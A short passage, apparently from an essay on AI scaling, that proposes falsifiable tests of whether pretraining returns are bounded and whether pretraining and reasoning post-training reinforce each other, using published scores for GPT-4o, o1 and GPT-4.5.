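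Someone who believes that returns are bounded could predict, for instance, that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute will raise the success rate on week-long software projects by less than five percentage points, while someone who disagrees would predict a larger gain. No finite experiment can prove that returns never end, but each increase in scale could prove one of the two predictions wrong.

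To test whether pretraining and post-training reinforce each other, laboratories would also need to combine several base models with several post-training recipes, much as Patel and Han combined model designs with text collections. The smallest such experiment would use two base models and two recipes, and public scores exist for three of the four combinations at OpenAI. GPT-4o scored 128. o1, which has the same loss as GPT-4o and so probably the same base model, scored 142 with reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scored 137 without it. The missing score is for a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5. If the two gains simply added up, that model would score about 151. A higher score would suggest that better prediction makes reasoning training more effective, and a lower score would suggest that pretraining and reasoning training partly teach the same skills.
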